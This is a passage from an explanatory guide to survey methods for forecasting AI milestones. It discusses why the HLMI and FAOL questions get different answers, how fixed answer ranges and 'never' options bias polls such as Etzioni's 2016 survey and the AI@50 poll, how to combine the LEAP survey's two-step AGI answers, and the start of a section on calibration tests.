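Whether a survey asks about HLMI or FAOL affects the answers much more than whether it asks for years or probabilities. AI Impacts also randomly assigns which of the two milestones respondents are asked about. In 2023, the dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

The definitions of HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same, and for both, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. If doing a job counts as a task, machines that can do every task can do every job, so FAOL cannot come after HLMI.

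In 2016, the median answer for the chance within twenty years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. By 2023, the medians were 30% and 2%. The ratio between them had fallen from 1,000 to 15, but the difference had grown from 10 percentage points to 28.

Answers this close to zero may be especially sensitive to how the question is asked. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These participants' estimates of the risk of human extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace knows of no other experiment that has found this, and it is unclear which set of answers is better. Small changes of wording within the usual format have much less effect. ESPAI includes several slightly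 different questions about extinction, and the median answer to each is 5% or 10%.

AI Impacts changed several things at once between the HLMI and FAOL questions. Random assignment therefore shows that the changes together affected the answers, but not which changes were responsible. The survey's other results help narrow this down.

Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the FAOL group could allow for a war or a ban on research. This could explain the gap only if they thought such a disruption was almost certain. Suppose they agreed with the HLMI group about undisrupted progress and thought that any disruption would rule out full automation for the whole period. They would need to put the chance of a disruption at 93% to lower the probability of full automation within 20 years from 30% to 2%, and few AI researchers can believe a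 disruption is that likely.

It is more plausible that respondents confused feasibility with adoption. "Full automation of labour" sounds like a description of an economy, regardless of the instructions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) raised this possibility in the preprint of the 2023 paper, based on their experience of testing the questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the same mistake, describing FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If people who write about the survey can misread the question, some respondents who took the survey in a quarter of an hour probably did too. But respondents could just as easily have confused feasibility with adoption when dating single occupations, and they still expected machines to match retail salespeople well before HLMI.

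The preprint also suggests that "occupations" may bring physical work to mind, while "tasks" does not. The survey offers a partial check, because AI Impacts asked the FAOL group to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Management and the arts were also in the top five. Apart from healthcare, most of this is desk work, so doubts about robots doing physical work don't seem to be the main reason the two wordings get different answers.

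Another possible explanation is that FAOL combines many hard cases and the hardest one sets the date, but this doesn't account for all the answers. If ten jobs each had an independent 80% chance of being automatable by some year, the chance for all ten would be only 11%. Real jobs are far from independent, since the same advances in AI would help with many of them. More importantly, HLMI is also a combination, because it covers every task. The difficulty of doing everything at once therefore can't explain why respondents gave two single jobs, surgeon and AI researcher, later dates than HLMI.

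That leaves the questions that lead up to FAOL. Respondents first give dates for four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for it before they reach FAOL. It would be odd to answer 80 years for one job and then 40 years for all jobs. The HLMI question doesn't ask respondents to consider the hardest case, and many may have a typical task in mind.

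The changes between 2022 and 2023 fit this account. Among people who named years, the trimmed average of the 50% dates moved earlier by about 38 years for FAOL, 32 for the job that respondents had picked as one of the last to be automated, 22 for AI researchers, 3 for retail salespeople and not at all for truck drivers. The FAOL date seems to follow the dates for the hardest jobs much more closely than those for the easy ones.

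This is the best-supported explanation, but it is not proven, because AI Impacts has always asked these questions in the same order. It also doesn't show which date deserves more trust. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of real difficulties they overlook when asked about "every task", or dwelling on the hardest jobs may make them too pessimistic.

A better experiment would vary each difference between the two questions separately. Half the respondents would get "tasks" and half "occupations", half would see the list of jobs first, and half would read the condition about undisrupted science. These choices combine into eight versions, and the nearly 2,500 people who answered one of the two questions in 2023 would have been enough for about 310 per version. Ideally, the experiment would also ask some people both questions, to see which answer they change when they notice the conflict.

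### How to find out which form predicts better

No study has settled whether fixed-years or fixed-probabilities questions give better forecasts of AI milestones. Laboratory results favour fixed-years questions, which ask for probabilities, but those results mostly concern facts that somebody already knows. Todd found that most groups had expected too little progress, so fixed-probabilities questions, which produce earlier dates, would have done better recently. But in a period of fast progress, any change that made the dates earlier would have helped, even an arbitrary one.

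ESPAI already contains much of what a proper test needs, because AI Impacts has asked about dozens of narrow tasks in both forms. The ten-year questions from 2016 came due in 2026, and those from 2023 will come due in 2033. Judges who had not seen the forecasts would first have to decide when each task became feasible. This would be difficult, because ESPAI counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, even if none has tried.

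The organiser then needs to score the two groups on equal terms. One way is to draw a curve through each person's three years, read off the probability at the ten-year mark, and compare Brier scores. This could put the fixed-probabilities group at a disadvantage, because the curve adds errors that the forecasters didn't make. The organiser should therefore also convert the other group's probabilities into years and score those with the asymmetric penalty that LEAP uses. If the same form of question scores better both times, the conversion doesn't explain its advantage.

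The number of milestones matters more than the number of respondents for judging which form is more accurate. Suppose one form typically gives 30% where the other gives 50%, as with HLMI at 20 years. If the milestone arrives, the Brier penalties are 0.49 and 0.25, and if it doesn't, they are 0.09 and 0.25. Over many such milestones, the 30% forecasts do better if fewer than 40% arrive, and the 50% forecasts do better if more do. If the true share were 50%, it would take about 100 independent milestones to show clearly that it was above 40%. ESPAI's 39 tasks would be too few even if they were independent, and they all depend on the general pace of AI.

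A convincing test would therefore include milestones from other fields, such as battery prices, drug approvals and rocket launches, where some happen later than expected and others earlier. Short deadlines would bring results within a year. One group of students could estimate how likely each event is by March, June and December, while a second names the months by which it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. A third group could answer in one form, see what their answers imply in the other, and revise them before submitting. One class would not be enough to settle the matter, but twenty classes using different questions might be.

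## Polls that offer fixed ranges of years

In most of the surveys described so far, respondents typed in their own years or probabilities. Quick polls in classrooms and on websites usually offer a short menu instead, such as "within 10 years", "10 to 25 years", "more than 25 years" and "never". Each option is an answer range, and the respondent either picks one or divides 100% among them. A menu saves time and makes the answers easy to count, but it also affects them. Respondents take the options as a sign of what a normal answer looks like, and they lean towards the middle ones. They also give a period more total probability if the organiser splits it into several options. A wide last range groups together people whose answers would differ by centuries.

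### What people learn from the options

In a classic experiment, *Response scales* (1985), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked 132 adults how much television they watched each day. One group chose from half-hour steps that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's options ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". Both scales let people report watching more than two and a half hours, but 11 of 68 people (16%) did so in the first group, compared with 24 of 64 (38%) in the second.

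Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response alternatives*, explain this as a reasonable inference by respondents. People assume that the researcher knows roughly how much television others watch and has put the typical amount in the middle of the answer options. Few people remember each evening's viewing separately, so they use the options to help them estimate. The effect was stronger when people reported on somebody else's viewing, and it disappeared when they could first refresh their memory with a programme guide. Nobody can look up the arrival date of HLMI, so timeline polls are probably among the cases where the options affect answers most.

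The answer options can also change how people interpret the question. In another experiment, people reported how often they felt "really annoyed". Those given only low-frequency options later described more serious annoyances than those given high-frequency options, apparently because they concluded that the researcher meant something rare. Few AI milestones have a settled definition, so the same could easily happen in a timeline poll. Respondents may picture a somewhat better chatbot if the options for "AGI" range from one to ten years, but something far more powerful if the options extend to 2300.

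The options can also mislead people who read the results. Experienced doctors were more likely to consider a twice-weekly symptom serious if the patient had reported it on a menu of low frequencies. Similarly, a student who picks 2050 looks like a sceptic on a menu that ends in 2060 but an enthusiast on one that ends in 2300.

### Moving and stretching the ranges

Central banks ask households to divide 100% probability among ranges of future inflation, and this has led to much larger experiments. *Measuring Inflation Expectations* (Becker, Duersch and Eife, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 Americans in December 2021, when inflation was around 7%. The standard question, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, has ten ranges centred on zero. Eight cover −12% to 12%, with an open-ended range on either side. Each respondent saw either this version or one of twelve others, and the table shows five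 of the thirteen. "Uncertainty" is the average standard deviation of respondents' distributions.

| Ranges offered | Average forecast | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.6% | 3.1 points |
| All moved down by 12 points | −0.3% | 3.8 points |
| All moved up by 12 points | 8.2% | 3.5 points |
| All twice as wide | 6.2% | 6.1 points |
| All half as wide | 4.6% | 1.8 points |

The −0.3% average is somewhat uncertain because moving the ranges down by 12 points made the top option "0% or higher", and the researchers had to assume a figure for people who chose it. The probability of falling prices doesn't require this assumption, because every version has a boundary at zero. People gave falling prices a 9% probability on the standard menu, 36% when the ranges moved down and 3% when they moved up.

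Widening the ranges doubled people's apparent uncertainty because they paid little attention to the width. They spread their probability over about six ranges on average, whether each range was wide or narrow. The same class may therefore seem quite sure about its timelines when a poll offers five-year ranges and very unsure when it offers twenty-year ranges.

Germany's central bank repeated part of the experiment with about 4,100 households in June 2022. Moving the ranges up by only four points raised the average forecast from 6.6% to 7.2% and nearly halved the probability that households assigned to falling prices.

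In the American experiment, Becker and colleagues also asked for a single inflation figure after the ranges. These figures did not differ significantly between people who had seen shifted menus and those who had seen the standard one. The menu seems to have changed how people filled in the ranges without changing what they expected, so pollsters can still find out what people expect by asking a plain question. There was little evidence that education or financial knowledge protected people from the menu's effect.

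In *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024) report asking the same American households in November 2020 to forecast inflation in two ways: by assigning probabilities to ten fixed ranges, and by naming their own low, medium and high figures. With the fixed ranges, about 30% of people gave some probability to all ten, including a fall in prices of more than 12%, which last happened in 1921. When people chose their own figures, almost nobody mentioned falling prices. The average forecast was 2.5% with the fixed ranges and 4.1% with the self-chosen figures, and inflation a year later was 6.9%. The self-chosen figures were closer, but one year in which inflation surprised nearly everyone isn't enough evidence that they are generally more accurate. They were also much too close together, with an average standard deviation of 1.4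 points, and about a quarter of respondents in effect gave only one figure.

### Splitting an option in two

Suppose a student has no idea when HLMI will arrive and spreads 100% probability evenly over the poll's options. The table shows two menus of five options, each covering the whole future.

| Menu A | Probability | Menu B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 20% | Within 5 years | 20% |
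| 10 to 20 years | 20% | 5 to 10 years | 20% |
| 20 to 40 years | 20% | 10 to 20 years | 20% |
| 40 to 80 years | 20% | 20 to 40 years | 20% |
| Later or never | 20% | Later or never | 20% |
| **Total within 10 years** | **20%** | **Total within 10 years** | **40%** |

The student puts the chance of HLMI within 10 years at 20% on menu A and 40% on menu B, only because menu B splits that decade into two ranges.

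The effect persists even when people have some opinion, as most do. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by splitting probability equally among the options, then adjust too little for what they know. They found the bias in five studies, both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. It was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes asking other people for probabilities, showed it.

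A simple model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats the answer as a weighted average of the person's own view and an equal split across the ranges offered. If someone really gives HLMI within 10 years a 10% chance, and the equal split has a third of the weight, their answer will be ⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 20%, or about 13%, on menu A. On menu B it will be ⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 40%, or 20%. A reader who sees only the second poll will think this person's probability is twice what it really is.

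The American inflation experiment implies roughly a third. The standard menu has ten ranges, two of them between −2% and 2%, and people gave those two a total probability of 13%. When Becker and colleagues split them into four, making twelve ranges altogether, the total rose to 17%. Someone who divides everything equally would have gone from 20% to 33%, so the actual rise was about a third as large. That rise could just about be due to chance, but a still finer split raised the total to 20%, which was clearly significant. A similarly fine split in Germany raised the total from 5.7% to 8.8%, a smaller rise in percentage points but about as large in proportion.

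People can split probability equally among possibilities even when a question lists no options. In a 2003 experiment, Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday. The events are identical, but the first wording suggests two possibilities, Sunday or not, and answers to it leaned towards one half. The second suggests seven, and answers leaned towards one seventh. A replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports the finding but describes it as more dependent on context than expected.

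On this account, a fixed-years question should pull answers towards 50%. Any such pull in ESPAI was weak for FAOL, where the median chance within 20 years was close to zero.

### A last range with no end

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, ran one of the first polls on AI timelines in the early 1970s. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. The options were 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years, and most people chose one of the last two. Someone who chose "more than 50" might have meant 2030 or 2500.

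Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had the same problem in 2016, which led to a public argument. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers with a long record of important work. The question quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied.

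| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September to argue that experts do not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He combined the last two groups, 92.5% of the total, and described their answer as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Inverse, a science news site, reported the same figure.

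The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". Dafoe and Russell objected that the survey had not asked about any threat, and argued that a danger more than 25 years away can still be worth preparing for, as with climate change. They also pointed out that Etzioni could equally have combined the "more than 25 years" group with the groups that chose earlier dates, and used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

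Both sums are correct. The 54 people in the middle belong with the 20 who said "never" if the question is whether superintelligence is close, and with the 6 who said 10 to 25 years if the question is whether it will ever happen. Dafoe and Russell were right that neither total measures how worried these people were. "Inevitable" is also too strong, since picking a date range means only that someone thinks arrival is more likely than not, or perhaps that this range seems the best of the four.

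Opinions within the group also varied widely. One respondent, whose comment BioEdge reprinted, wrote: "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." The published results would have been the same whether all 54 people had meant 2042 or 2500, but the share of fellows expecting superintelligence by 2042 would have been three-quarters in the first case and 7.5% in the second.

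The 0% for the first ten years is just as easy to misread. A fellow might give superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 25% in the following 15 years, 45% later and 20% never. That fellow would tick "more than 25 years" despite seeing a 35% chance of it arriving sooner. If all 80 fellows had held this view, the first option would still have received no votes. A poll that lets people tick only one box records the range each person finds most likely, which gives wide ranges an advantage.

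Dafoe and Russell considered the results "entirely consistent" with Bostrom's survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which Etzioni had set out to challenge. More than half of its respondents had put the 50% year for human-level AI more than 25 years away, and superintelligence is a harder milestone. They seem right, but the last range in Etzioni's survey was so wide that its results would be consistent with almost any other survey in which most people expect a long wait. In a reply that November, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by his article as a source of "unique data", and wrote that the two sides still differed on many details.

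### Twenty-one positions on the EA Forum

Offering more options avoids most of this. In *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, from around the end of 2025, a user of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, asked by what year AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that human experts do now. Voters placed themselves on a line with 21 positions and were supposed to choose their median year. The positions went up one year at a time from 2026 to 2030, then in growing steps to 2300, with 2050 in the middle of the line. The last two positions were "later" and "never".

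The median was 2035, the seventh position. Random voting would have given a median of about 2050, so most voters were not simply clicking near the middle. Any pull towards 2050 would have made the result later than voters' real opinion. The early years had more than their share of options, with five of the 21 positions (24%) covering 2026 to 2030, but only about 15% of voters chose them. That percentage could still be higher than it would have been without a menu, and finding out would require a second version of the poll with different positions.

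The organiser also compared the result with LessWrong, a related forum about reasoning and AI, where the median was 2030. The five-year difference is only two steps in the poll's options, from 2030 to 2032 to 2035. The organiser thought that people who work on AI were more likely to vote and would have shorter timelines, so the median across the whole movement would be even later. Because the voters were volunteers, differences in who took part could explain the whole gap between the two sites.

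A median from a menu of fixed options can look more exact than it is. In a second question, about the "singularity", the median was 2038.5, which is halfway between the neighbouring options 2037 and 2040. The organiser estimated that the AGI median would have been about 2034 instead of 2035 if people could have entered any year. The median for a third question, about when the world would "get crazy", was also 2035. But the organiser matched each person's answers and found that people typically expected the craziness about three years after AGI.

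Some voters struggled with the format. The software treated each position as a degree of agreement, so a vote for 2029 appeared as "70% 2026", and readers had to look up the real year in a list. One commenter was sure that AGI by 2035 was extremely unlikely but had no idea how to choose a median from a span of 275 years. They drew a random number, got 2158, and asked why their own guess should be any better. A fixed-years question would have suited this commenter much better, because they could have just given a low probability for 2035.

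### Ten readers on Prolific

In another informal poll, the organiser paid ten people on Prolific, a website that recruits members of the public for surveys, to read an article that makes the case for AI safety. Seven of them chose "within 10 years" for the arrival of human-level AI, and three chose "within 20 years". The other options were before 2100 and after 2100.

With ten people, the 70% is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%, and that assumes the ten were a random sample of the public. Commenters also doubted that paid survey-takers read and respond as people do in ordinary life. Random clicking is not a good explanation for all ten answers falling in the two earliest of the four options, since that would happen by chance only about once in a thousand polls.

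The effect of the article is harder to separate from that of the answer options. The article may have persuaded people that AI is close, or they may have thought so already. The options may also have encouraged early answers, because half of them fell within the next 20 years and only one covered the rest of the century. Someone who expected human-level AI in 25 years had to choose an option that also covered 2099. To separate these influences, the organiser would have needed far more than ten people, including a group that didn't read the article and a group given different options.

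### When ranges are useful, and how to set them

Ranges make sense when speed matters more than detail, as in a show of hands at the start of a lesson. Schwarz and Hippler note that more people leave a question blank when they have to come up with their own answer, especially people with less education. Ranges also work well when a decision depends on a particular date. If a school wants to know whether its students expect AI to do most office work before they finish their training, it can offer two options, "before 2031" and "2031 or later, or never".

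Polls that offer fixed ranges are much less useful for measuring how opinion changes. Becker and colleagues show that a menu's bias may not cancel out even if everybody always gets the same menu, because the pull towards the middle depends on how far the person's own view is from it. Suppose a menu centred on 2050 moves every answer a quarter of the way towards that year. A class whose real median is 2060 will report 2057 or 2058, and a later class whose real median is 2040 will report 2042 or 2043. The poll will show a change of 15 years when the true change is 20.

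The safest approach is to ask respondents for a year in their own words before showing any options. The organiser can then sort the answers into ranges, and sort them again if the first ranges turn out badly. If the poll also needs probabilities, software can centre the ranges on each person's year. Becker, Duersch and colleagues (2024), in *Using point forecasts to anchor probabilistic survey scales*, tested this with inflation forecasts from about 3,500 German households. With the standard ranges, 32% of people put some probability in an open-ended range, compared with 10% with the personal ranges. The share whose answers had two or more separate peaks, often a sign of confusion, fell from 9% to 3%. People did not find the personal version any harder.

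Their answers also agreed much better with the single figure they had given earlier, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who carelessly fills in the middle of a menu will seem consistent if the menu is centred on their previous answer. Centring the menu this way also risks holding people to a first guess they would otherwise have revised.

Students with only pencil and paper can set their own ranges by writing down several years, such as an early, a middle and a late one. Eyting and Schmidt (2021) tested a version of this in the laboratory, with rewards for accuracy. Their participants found it faster and easier than dividing probability among preset ranges, and it was more accurate when people's beliefs differed a lot, as they do for AI timelines. The years will probably be too close together, as they were for inflation, but asking separately for an early (10%) year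 and a late (90%) year should help.

If a fixed menu is unavoidable, equal widths are better than narrow ranges in the years that interest the organiser most, because people assign extra probability to narrow ranges. Equal widths are impractical over a long future, but the organiser can still avoid splitting the next decade into five ranges and leaving the rest of the century as one. The last dated range should extend far enough that few people need the open-ended one after it, and a quick trial with a dozen people will usually show whether it does. "I don't know" needs its own option, and so does "never", which means something different from "later". Schwarz and Hippler found that people seldom use an "other" box to give an answer missing from the list, so adding one won't make up for missing options.

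The order of the options is a smaller worry. Order matters a good deal when the options are separate opinions, but Schwarz and Hippler report that it rarely matters when the options form a natural sequence, as years do.

An organiser can measure the effect of the menu by randomly giving each respondent one of two versions, such as menus A and B above. Both have boundaries at 10, 20 and 40 years, so the totals up to those points can be compared. Reliably detecting a difference as large as the one for television, 16% against 38%, would take about 65 people per version. This is more than one class, but a year group or a large lecture would be enough.

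## The answer "never" and forecasts with no end date

People who choose "never" in a poll on AI timelines can mean different things. Some believe the milestone is impossible in principle. Others think it is possible but too distant to name a year, or they expect a war, a ban or a collective decision to stop the research first. A few reject the question and choose "never" as the closest available option. "Never" also isn't a number, so an organiser can't average it with the years other people give. Leaving out these answers makes the group seem to expect the milestone sooner than it does.

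### What people mean by "never"

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, separated some of these meanings. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 experts, mostly from AI research, philosophy and related fields, about digital minds, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The experts estimated the probability that digital minds are possible in principle, that anyone will ever create one, and that one will be created by particular years. The average answers were 86.4% for possible, 70.7% for ever created and 62.6% for created by 2100. These averages imply a 13.6% chance that digital minds are impossible, 15.7% that they are possible but never created, 8.1% that the first is created after 2100, and 62.6% that it is created by then.

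| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | 13.6% |
| Possible, but nobody ever creates one | 15.7% |
| Created after 2100 | 8.1% |
| Created by 2100 | 62.6% |

A poll with a single "never" option would merge the first two rows, and some people who expect the third outcome might choose it too. Caviola and Saad recruited partly from groups that study digital minds, so other researchers would probably assign higher probabilities to the first two rows.

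When the experts explained their dates, the obstacle they mentioned most often by far was a catastrophe that would come first, such as human extinction or loss of control over AI. This risk accumulates, so it should lower the probabilities for later years more than for earlier ones. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 0.5% a year, it would be about 5% over 10 years and 31% over 75. Some experts mentioned regulation, or a decision not to create beings that people would have obligations to. At least one suggested that there may be no fact of the matter about whether digital minds are possible, a view that forecasters can't express as a percentage.

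Instructions can rule out some of these meanings. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", as ESPAI later did for HLMI. Someone whose only reason to doubt that HLMI will arrive is the risk of nuclear war should therefore not answer "never". It is less clear whether a worldwide ban on AI research counts as such a disruption, since its supporters wouldn't call it negative.

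### The Dartmouth poll of 2006

In July 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark fifty years since the summer project that launched AI as a field. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with a wireless voting device. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller had attended, and he and Bostrom later obtained them. One question asked for the earliest date when machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence".

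| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

Leaving out the 50 people who said "never" would raise the share expecting this within 50 years from 19% (23 of 123) to 32% (23 of 73).

As in Etzioni's survey, people could pick only one option, so the 41% is the share who chose "never", not the probability the group gave it. Someone who put 40% on "never" and 15% on each of the four dated ranges would have chosen "never".

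The same audience said "never" much less often when asked two related questions about when people would understand the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. For the brain's basic operations, 19 of 89 voters (21%) said never, and for its overall architecture, 15 of 110 (14%) did. The architecture question had only 13 fewer voters than the earlier question, too few to explain the drop in "never" votes from 50 to 15.

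The difference may come from the phrase "every other aspect of human intelligence". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports researcher Luke Muehlhauser's suggestion that some voters thought the question was partly about consciousness. Someone who thinks a computer could reproduce human thought without feeling anything could then answer "never" to the first question and still give a date for the other two. Muehlhauser also points out that many of the voters were probably students, so the 41% is weak evidence of expert opinion at the time.

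### A "never" box for each probability

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a survey to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 replied. The survey defined HLMI as a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. For each of the three probabilities, respondents could choose a year or tick "never."

| Probability of HLMI | Ticked "never" | Median year, other respondents | Mean year, other respondents |
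|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 (1.2%) | 2022 | 2036 |
| 50% | 7 (4.1%) | 2040 | 2081 |
| 90% | 28 (16.5%) | 2075 | 2183 |

Tying "never" to a probability makes its meaning more precise. Ticking it for 90% means only that the probability will never get that high, so someone who thinks HLMI has an 85% chance of ever arriving should tick it. If everyone answered consistently, two people put the chance of HLMI ever arriving below 10%, five put it between 10% and 50%, and 21 put it between 50% and 90%. So only seven of the 170 thought HLMI would probably never arrive. Doing most jobs is a much easier milestone than simulating every aspect of human intelligence, and different people answered, so the huge difference from the Dartmouth result may not reflect a change in opinion.

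Müller and Bostrom state that they left the "never" answers out of the averages. This makes little difference to the 50% year, but it matters for the 90% year. If everyone who didn't tick "never" gave a year, 142 people gave one, and about half of them, 71, named 2075 or earlier. That is only 42% of all 170 respondents. A median for all respondents must include the 28 "never" answers, ranked after every year. It then falls at about the 60th percentile of the people who gave years, which is probably well after 2075.

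A mean can't include "never" unless somebody invents a year for it. Counting it as the year 3000 would move the mean 90% year from 2183 to 2318, and counting it as 5000 would move it to 2647. The median is the same in both cases, because it depends only on "never" coming after the other answers. If more than half the group says "never", the median is "never", and the organiser should report that.

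Even without a "never" box, respondents can give answers that amount to "never". ESPAI respondents typed in a number of years, and Adamczewski found that the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Some people had presumably typed an enormous number to mean "never" or something close to it. In their survey on subjective experience in AI, Dreksler and colleagues excluded answers of the year 9999 or later.

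A more serious problem is that the American public's median probability for "never" in that survey was 25%. At least half of these people therefore gave the milestone at most a 75% chance of ever arriving, so there was no year by which they thought it 90% likely, yet those who got the fixed-probabilities questions still had to name one.

Some sceptics don't tick "never" even when a survey offers it. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and about 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only seven people ticked "never" for the 50% year, so most of these 30 must have named a year or left the question blank. Some may have ticked the "No method" answer carelessly, or meant only that no single method would be enough.

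Other sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, author of *What Computers Can't Do*, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. Counting him as a "never" would be a guess, but leaving him out removes a well-known critic from the results. Müller and Bostrom had invited the most-cited researchers to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". They pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got only three more responses, too few to show whether the others were more sceptical.

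People who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence received about 20% of the invitations but sent 42% of the replies. A group with fewer of these enthusiasts would probably have chosen "never" more often.

### A distribution that stays below 100%

The way to include "never" in a forecast is to let the timeline distribution level off below 100%. Write F(t) for the probability that the milestone has arrived by year t, and choose a far date T, such as 2100. The organiser first asks for F(T), the chance that the milestone arrives by then. The second question asks when it will arrive, assuming that it does so by T. The answers to this give a second curve, G(t), which reaches 100% at T. For any year up to T,

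F(t) = F(T) × G(t).

The overall chance reaches p in the year when G(t) reaches p / F(T). If someone gives a 60% chance by 2100, their overall median is the year when G reaches 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%. If they give a 40% chance by 2100, G would have to reach 0.5 / 0.4, or 125%, so they have no median year before 2100. In a group median, this person should count as later than everyone whose median is before 2100.

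The remaining probability, 1 − F(T), covers both "later" and "never". If an organiser asks whether the milestone will ever arrive, a "no" can never be confirmed, whereas a forecast for 2100 can be scored in 2100. Ending the forecast at 2100 may also lose little information, since the average probability of creation after 2100 was only about 8% in Caviola and Saad's survey.

Fixed-years questions already leave this remainder open, so only fixed-probabilities questions need the extra first step.

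### AGI before 2100 in the LEAP survey

The Forecasting Research Institute used the two-step form in the April and May 2026 wave of LEAP. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

Panellists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050, which together imply only a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050.

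The overall chance reaches 50% when G(t) reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so a straight line puts it in about 2057. The overall chance reaches 25% in about 2042 and 75% after 2065, and it doesn't reach 90% before 2100. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40%.

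The Institute's heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which readers could easily take to mean an overall 50% chance. Besides "never", the missing 20% includes AGI that arrives after 2099 and AGI that arrives earlier but that most of the panel doesn't accept as AGI.

Multiplying the two medians gives only a rough answer, because the expert who gives the median answer to the first question may not give the median answer to the second.

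| Forecaster | Happens before 2100 | By 2050, if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

The medians of the two answers multiply to 40%, but the median of the members' overall forecasts is 28.5%. The two methods would agree if ranking the members by either answer gave the same order. That is plausible for AGI, since people who are nearly sure it will come probably tend to expect it sooner, but we can't confirm it from the published medians. The organiser should multiply each person's two answers before taking the median.

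Adding and subtracting medians causes similar problems. The AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues gave a median probability of 70% that AI would have subjective experience by 2100, and 10% that it never would, which seems to leave 20% for after 2100. The averages were 61% and 29%, which leaves only 10%. Averages of probabilities add up correctly when the same people answer every question. Only about half of the sample answered the question about 2100, but they were assigned to it at random, so the error should be small. The average for "never" was nearly three times the median because a quarter of the researchers gave "never" a probability of 50% or more.

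In the two-step form, respondents may forget the condition when they reach the second question. If someone names a late year partly because AGI might never come, multiplying by 80% counts that doubt twice. To check for this, an organiser can ask a random half of the group directly for the overall chance by 2050 and compare it with the other half's multiplied answers. In a third question, the organiser can ask people to divide any leftover probability among "after 2100", "impossible", "prevented by a catastrophe" and "people choose not to build it". Those who think the question makes no sense need a separate box, and the organiser should report how many tick it.

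## Calibration tests and training with students and experts

Every timeline distribution depends on how sure the respondent feels. Calibration tests measure how accurate that confidence is, using questions whose answers are known or soon will be. People do poorly enough on these tests to affect how a stated "90% year" should be read, and training only partly improves their results.

### Scoring ten intervals

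In a true/false test, people answer each question and state how likely they are to be right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. The organiser then takes all the answers given with, say, 80% confidence and counts how many were correct. If only 65% were, the group is overconfident at that level.

In an interval test, people give a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. For example, a student might be 90% confident that the Danube is between 1,500 and 4,000 kilometres long. The organiser then counts how many ranges miss the true value.

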